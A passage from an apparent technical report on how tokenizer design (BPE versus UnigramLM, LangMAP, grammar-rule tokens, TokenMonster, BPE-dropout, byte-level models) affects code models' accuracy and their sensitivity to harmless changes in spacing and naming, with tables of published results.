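| 0 | – | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 1 | −17.0% | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| 2 | −24.3% | 67.0 | 56.8 |
| 3 | −33.7% | 56.7 | 45.5 |
| 4 | −38.1% | 54.3 | 43.7 |

Chirkova and Troshin found that merging punctuation marks into single tokens did not lower quality on any task, and it cut generation time by 20 to 23 percent on the two tasks they timed. Letting a token combine a dot with a word made little difference to translation but lowered the score for writing Java from a description. Translation became much worse only when a token could combine several words and punctuation marks.

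In one translation, the inner loop should have started at `l + 1`. The Level 3 model instead used a single token for `range ( 0 ,`, which set the start to zero, so the loop processed some pairs of elements twice. Chirkova and Troshin read through the model's output and found that such mistakes rarely made a program wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that a token harms a model simply because it crosses a grammar boundary. But two models with the same accuracy can differ in how often an extra space flips their answers, and this experiment could not detect that. PLBART is also far smaller than the models in Li and colleagues' study.

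### Splitting names into their words

The way a tokenizer splits names matters more for changes of casing. Chirkova and Troshin compared BPE with another algorithm, UnigramLM, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. To tokenize a string, it chooses the segmentation whose token probabilities have the highest product:

score of a segmentation = φ(t₁) × φ(t₂) × … × φ(tₘ)

Here, φ(t) is the probability of token t. Suppose a vocabulary offers two ways to split `.factorial`, with these invented probabilities:

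| Segmentation | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| ".factor" + "ial" | 0.00001 × 0.0001 | 0.000000001 |
| "." + "factorial" | 0.04 × 0.000002 | 0.00000008 |

UnigramLM would split ".factorial" into "." and "factorial", because the product of their probabilities is 80 times higher than that of the alternative split. BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so an early merge can rule out a better split later.

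UnigramLM and BPE split 80 percent of identifiers in the same way. For the rest, Chirkova and Troshin took 150,000 Python identifiers made of at least two words and compared each identifier's tokens with its words, as marked by capitals or underscores. They divided the number of pieces that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 26.6 percent for UnigramLM and 15.2 percent for BPE.

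BPE often detached the first capital letter of a word. For example, it split `PA_Hierarchy_ID` into "PA", "_H", "ierarchy" and "_ID", while UnigramLM kept "Hierarchy" whole. A tokenizer that splits names at word boundaries should produce more similar tokens for the camelCase and snake_case versions of a name, but Chirkova and Troshin did not test this by renaming identifiers.

UnigramLM also improved average quality slightly. It beat BPE by about one standard deviation in three of the eight tests, and the results were very close in the other five.

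### New splits from an existing vocabulary

Retraining a large model with a new tokenizer takes a lot of compute. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps a model's vocabulary but changes how the tokenizer chooses between possible segmentations. The method replaces BPE's merge order with UnigramLM probabilities, estimated separately for each language, including programming languages.

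To tokenize a string, LangMAP finds the best segmentation under each language's probabilities, then returns the one with the highest score overall:

chosen segmentation = the t₁ … tₘ that maximizes φˡ(t₁) × … × φˡ(tₘ), over all languages l and all segmentations of the string

The user does not have to specify the text's language. Meister and colleagues estimated each set of probabilities from 25 million tokens, although the values stabilized after about a thousand documents.

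They applied the method to eight tokenizers and nine programming languages, including Python, Java, C++ and Go. Their main measure uses the syntax tree, whose leaves are roughly the program's grammar tokens. A leaf is aligned if it starts and ends at subword token boundaries. The table gives the average change across the 72 combinations of tokenizer and language.

| Measure | Change | Combinations that improved |
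|---|---|---|
| Aligned leaves, all kinds | +0.027 | 100% |
| Aligned identifiers | +0.028 | 99% |
| Aligned operators | +0.025 | 97% |
| Aligned delimiters, such as brackets | +0.030 | 100% |
| Aligned literals | +0.029 | 93% |
| Aligned keywords | +0.003 | 51% |
| Identifiers split into several tokens | −0.009 | 94% |
| Tokens per identifier | −0.024 | 86% |

The improvement is consistent but small. About 27 more leaves per 1,000 are aligned, and about nine fewer identifiers per 1,000 are split. LangMAP can only use tokens already in the vocabulary, so a rare name with no token of its own stays split.

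Meister and colleagues did not train a code model with the new splits, so these figures don't show whether its answers would improve or become more stable. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on natural languages and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Only one of nine differences from the original tokenizer was statistically significant, a rise from 95.3 to 96.4 percent for Qwen in Hungarian. Llama showed no significant gain in Hungarian.

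Better alignment between tokens and the parts of words did not predict better accuracy either. Across the nine combinations of model and language, the correlation was negative but not distinguishable from zero. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting text in every language tested. Better alignment is therefore weak evidence of a better model for code as well.

Meister and colleagues note that switching an existing model to LangMAP makes the model worse unless developers train it further, because it was trained on its original segmentations.

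LangMAP could make the splits of `.factorial` and `. factorial` more similar by keeping the name whole in both. But the model would still receive "factorial" in one case and " factorial", with a leading space, in the other.

### Writing programs as grammar rules

*Grammar-Based Code Representation* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces most of a program's text with grammar rules. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, and the software lists the tree's rules in order, with one token per rule. Only names and values use ordinary subword tokens.

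In one example, a function called `get_sum_parity` returns `(a + b) % 2`. One token represents a function with a name, parameters and a body, and another represents a returned value computed with `%`. The name is still split into "get", "_sum" and "_parity". The model's output has the same form, and software converts it back into normal code.

Liang and colleagues continued training three existing models on about 10 billion tokens of Python code in this form. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with ordinary tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on two sets of Python tasks.

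| Model | HumanEval, ordinary tokens | HumanEval, grammar rules | MBPP, ordinary tokens | MBPP, grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43.9 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

For the 1.5B model on HumanEval with grammar rules, Liang and colleagues print both 63.4 and 65.9, and the table uses the lower figure.

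Grammar rules helped in all six comparisons, though the gain was smallest for the largest model. On HumanEval, the 7B model gained 7.9 points, which means it solved 13 more of the 164 problems. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in the far larger models that programmers use today.

Liang and colleagues think that grammar rules produce the gain by making small but important differences easier to detect. Leaving out the brackets in `(a + b) % 2` changes only two ordinary tokens, but the list of grammar rules changes by six edits. Across pairs of faulty and corrected programs, the average number of edits rose from 14.33 with ordinary tokens to 27.43 with grammar rules. Fewer syntax errors cannot explain the gain, because the models trained on ordinary tokens almost never made any.

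They also trained models to judge whether a program was correct. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B had an F1 score of 67.1 with ordinary tokens and 79.3 with grammar rules. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of correct programs the model finds with how often it is right when it calls a program correct. The model with grammar rules had also received the extra training on Python, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

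Liang and colleagues tested the opposite of what Li and colleagues measured. They used programs that look alike but behave differently, whereas a harmless edit changes how a program looks without changing its behavior. A model could get better at telling similar-looking programs apart without becoming more stable under harmless edits.

Judging by the design, `f(x)` and `f( x )` would give such a model the same input, because the syntax tree omits optional spaces. Renaming would still change the input, because names remain ordinary tokens. Redundant parentheses caused many flips in Aditi's test on hardware code, and they might have even more effect here, because the tree in the example contains a node for each bracketed expression.

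The approach also needs code that a parser can read. Liang and colleagues warn that it may work poorly on unfinished code, missing brackets, and code mixed with prose, all of which occur in code editors and chat prompts.

### The same token for different spellings

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" and " hello", and often a third for "Hello". A tokenizer could use the same token for all three and record the space or the capital separately. TokenMonster, an open-source tokenizer, does something similar. It limits how many token sequences can represent the same word, and it looks ahead in the text before splitting it.

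To compare tokenizers, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizer. Each had about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and tokens shared by several models started with the same embeddings. They then asked the models simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in five languages, and repeated the questions with typos, missing accents, unusual notation and other changes. They excluded programming tasks because models of this size gave inconsistent results on them.

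Their measure is the share of a model's accuracy that it loses:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

If accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent, the relative drop is 20/80, or 0.25. Gains and losses can cancel out in this measure, as they can in the accuracy change in Li and colleagues' study. The table gives results for five of the tokenizers on English questions, and each tokenizer's average over all kinds of change in all languages.

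| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos and other noise | LaTeX formulas | Scientific notation and diagrams | Styled characters | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
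| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

TokenMonster had the smallest overall drop, even though its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that its consistent tokens explain this, but they call the explanation speculation. The 14 tokenizers differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which feature caused the smaller drop. The model with TokenMonster was also less accurate on the original questions.

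Formulas and scientific notation are the closest to code in this test, because spaces and symbols matter in them as they do in code. TokenMonster did much better than average on scientific notation but about average on formulas. It might reduce the effect of spaces and capitals in code, but these results support that only indirectly.

Increasing model size helped much less than changing the tokenizer. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 for one with 7 billion. In Li and colleagues' study, model size significantly affected sensitivity to spacing but not to naming.

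### Training on random splits

A developer can train a model to cope with inconsistent splits instead of making the splits more consistent. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita proposed in 2020, can split the same word differently each time it appears in training. At each step of splitting a word, the software ignores each available merge with a fixed probability, then applies the earliest-learned merge that is left. It stops when none is left.

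The toy vocabulary from the start of the report normally splits "lowest" into `low` and `est`. If the software has a 10 percent chance of ignoring each merge, it returns this split about 81 percent of the time. Otherwise, the model might receive `lo` + `w` + `est` or `low` + `es` + `t`. Developers usually turn the randomness off after training.

A code model trained with random splitting would sometimes receive `sorted_lst` with "lst" whole and sometimes with it in pieces. It would also sometimes receive " factorial" as a space followed by smaller pieces, some of which also occur in `.factorial`. Both could help it treat the variants alike. Random splitting would not teach it that an optional space is harmless, because the text never changes. The model would need training data with programs in several formats to learn that.

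Chirkova and Troshin list random splitting among the options they varied but report no results for it. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend further research on BPE-dropout because it might combine the shorter sequences of subword tokenization with some of the robustness of byte-level tokenization.

Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2 7B became less sensitive to unusual segmentations during ordinary pretraining, although it had seen hardly any. Deliberately training a model on them should help more, but it could also slow learning. Dong and Qin's results suggest that what a model learns from one segmentation carries over only partly to another, so a model trained on many segmentations may need more data.

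A direct test would be to train two code models that differ only in whether they use BPE-dropout, then apply Li and colleagues' 24 rules to the inputs of both. If BPE-dropout works as intended, it should lower the flip rate most in programs with a fragment change. A similar drop in all programs would suggest that the training had made the model more stable in general.

### Models that read bytes

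A byte-level model receives each byte of the text as a separate token, so it has no learned vocabulary that splits words. In English text and most code, a byte is one character. ByT5, Google's byte-level version of T5, needs only 259 distinct tokens.

Adding a space or changing a name's style therefore cannot re-split the characters around it:

| Code | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `.factorial` | . f a c t o r i a l |
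| `. factorial` | . ␣ f a c t o r i a l |
| `sortedLst` | s o r t e d L s t |
| `sorted_lst` | s o r t e d _ l s t |

With byte-level tokenization, the letters of "factorial" have the same embeddings with or without the added space. But the space still adds a token and moves every later character one position to the right, so the model's answer can change. Byte-level tokenization can prevent changes in how names are split into fragments, but it does not remove the effects of an unfamiliar style or the model's general instability.

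In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer had the smallest drop of 14 models on English spelling and grammar errors, but its overall average drop of 0.22 was the same as that of three models with subword tokens. These tests used prose, so a byte-level model's sensitivity to formatting in code could be quite different.

Zheng et al. and Phan et al. tried using single characters or bytes for code, but with models trained on subword tokens, so their mixed results do not show how a model trained on bytes would perform.

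Chirkova and Troshin trained models on smaller pieces by reducing the vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 2,000, which split `reachable` into "re", "ach" and "able". The share of translated programs that passed their tests hardly changed, from 65.3 to 66.1 percent in Python and from 57.1 to 56.2 percent in Java. Scores rose slightly for writing and summarizing code and fell slightly for recognizing equivalent functions. This suggests that smaller pieces need not make a code model less accurate, though 2,000 tokens is still far more than 259.

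The main drawback is that the same code takes more tokens, about a third more with the small vocabulary and even more with bytes. In the training data of Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. A byte-level model therefore has to process nearly five times as many tokens for the same text, or use an architecture that groups bytes inside the network.

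### Why a tokenizer cannot ignore every optional space

A tokenizer is lossless if software can turn its tokens back into exactly the original text:

decode(encode(x)) = x, for every text x

A lossless tokenizer cannot give `f(x)` and `f( x )` the same tokens, because decoding a sequence of tokens can produce only one text. It can use the same tokens for the names and brackets, as a byte-level tokenizer does, but it also has to encode the spaces.

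A model can be fully invariant to optional spaces only if the software discards them. PLBART's preprocessing removes the formatting from Java code before the tokenizer runs, so a Java program with extra spaces gives the model the same input as one without. In Python code, it replaces line breaks and changes of indentation with the markers NEW_LINE, INDENT and DEDENT. These markers preserve the block structure, which Python needs, but not whether the programmer indented by two spaces or four.

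The model then learns to write code in this form too. In the translation example, it produced `for l in range ( 0 , arr_size - 1 ) :`, with spaces between all the grammar tokens. This runs correctly, but few programmers would want it in their files, so a formatter has to tidy it. PLBART's preparation also removes comments, which often explain what the code is meant to do.

XGLM's tokenizer makes a similar tradeoff by first converting styled characters, such as letters in a decorative font, to plain ones. The model's relative drop on styled characters was 0.11, compared with an average of 0.53. But as Altıntaş and colleagues point out, this conversion also means that the tokenizer cannot faithfully represent styled characters and the model cannot write them.

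How much spacing a developer can remove from code depends on the model's task. A model that only labels code as safe or vulnerable does not need to reproduce the spacing, so it could read code without it. A general code model has to write files that follow a project's style, and a coding agent may also have to quote the exact lines it is replacing, including their spaces. For these uses, the tokenizer has to keep the spaces, and the model has to learn in training that most of them do not change what a program does.
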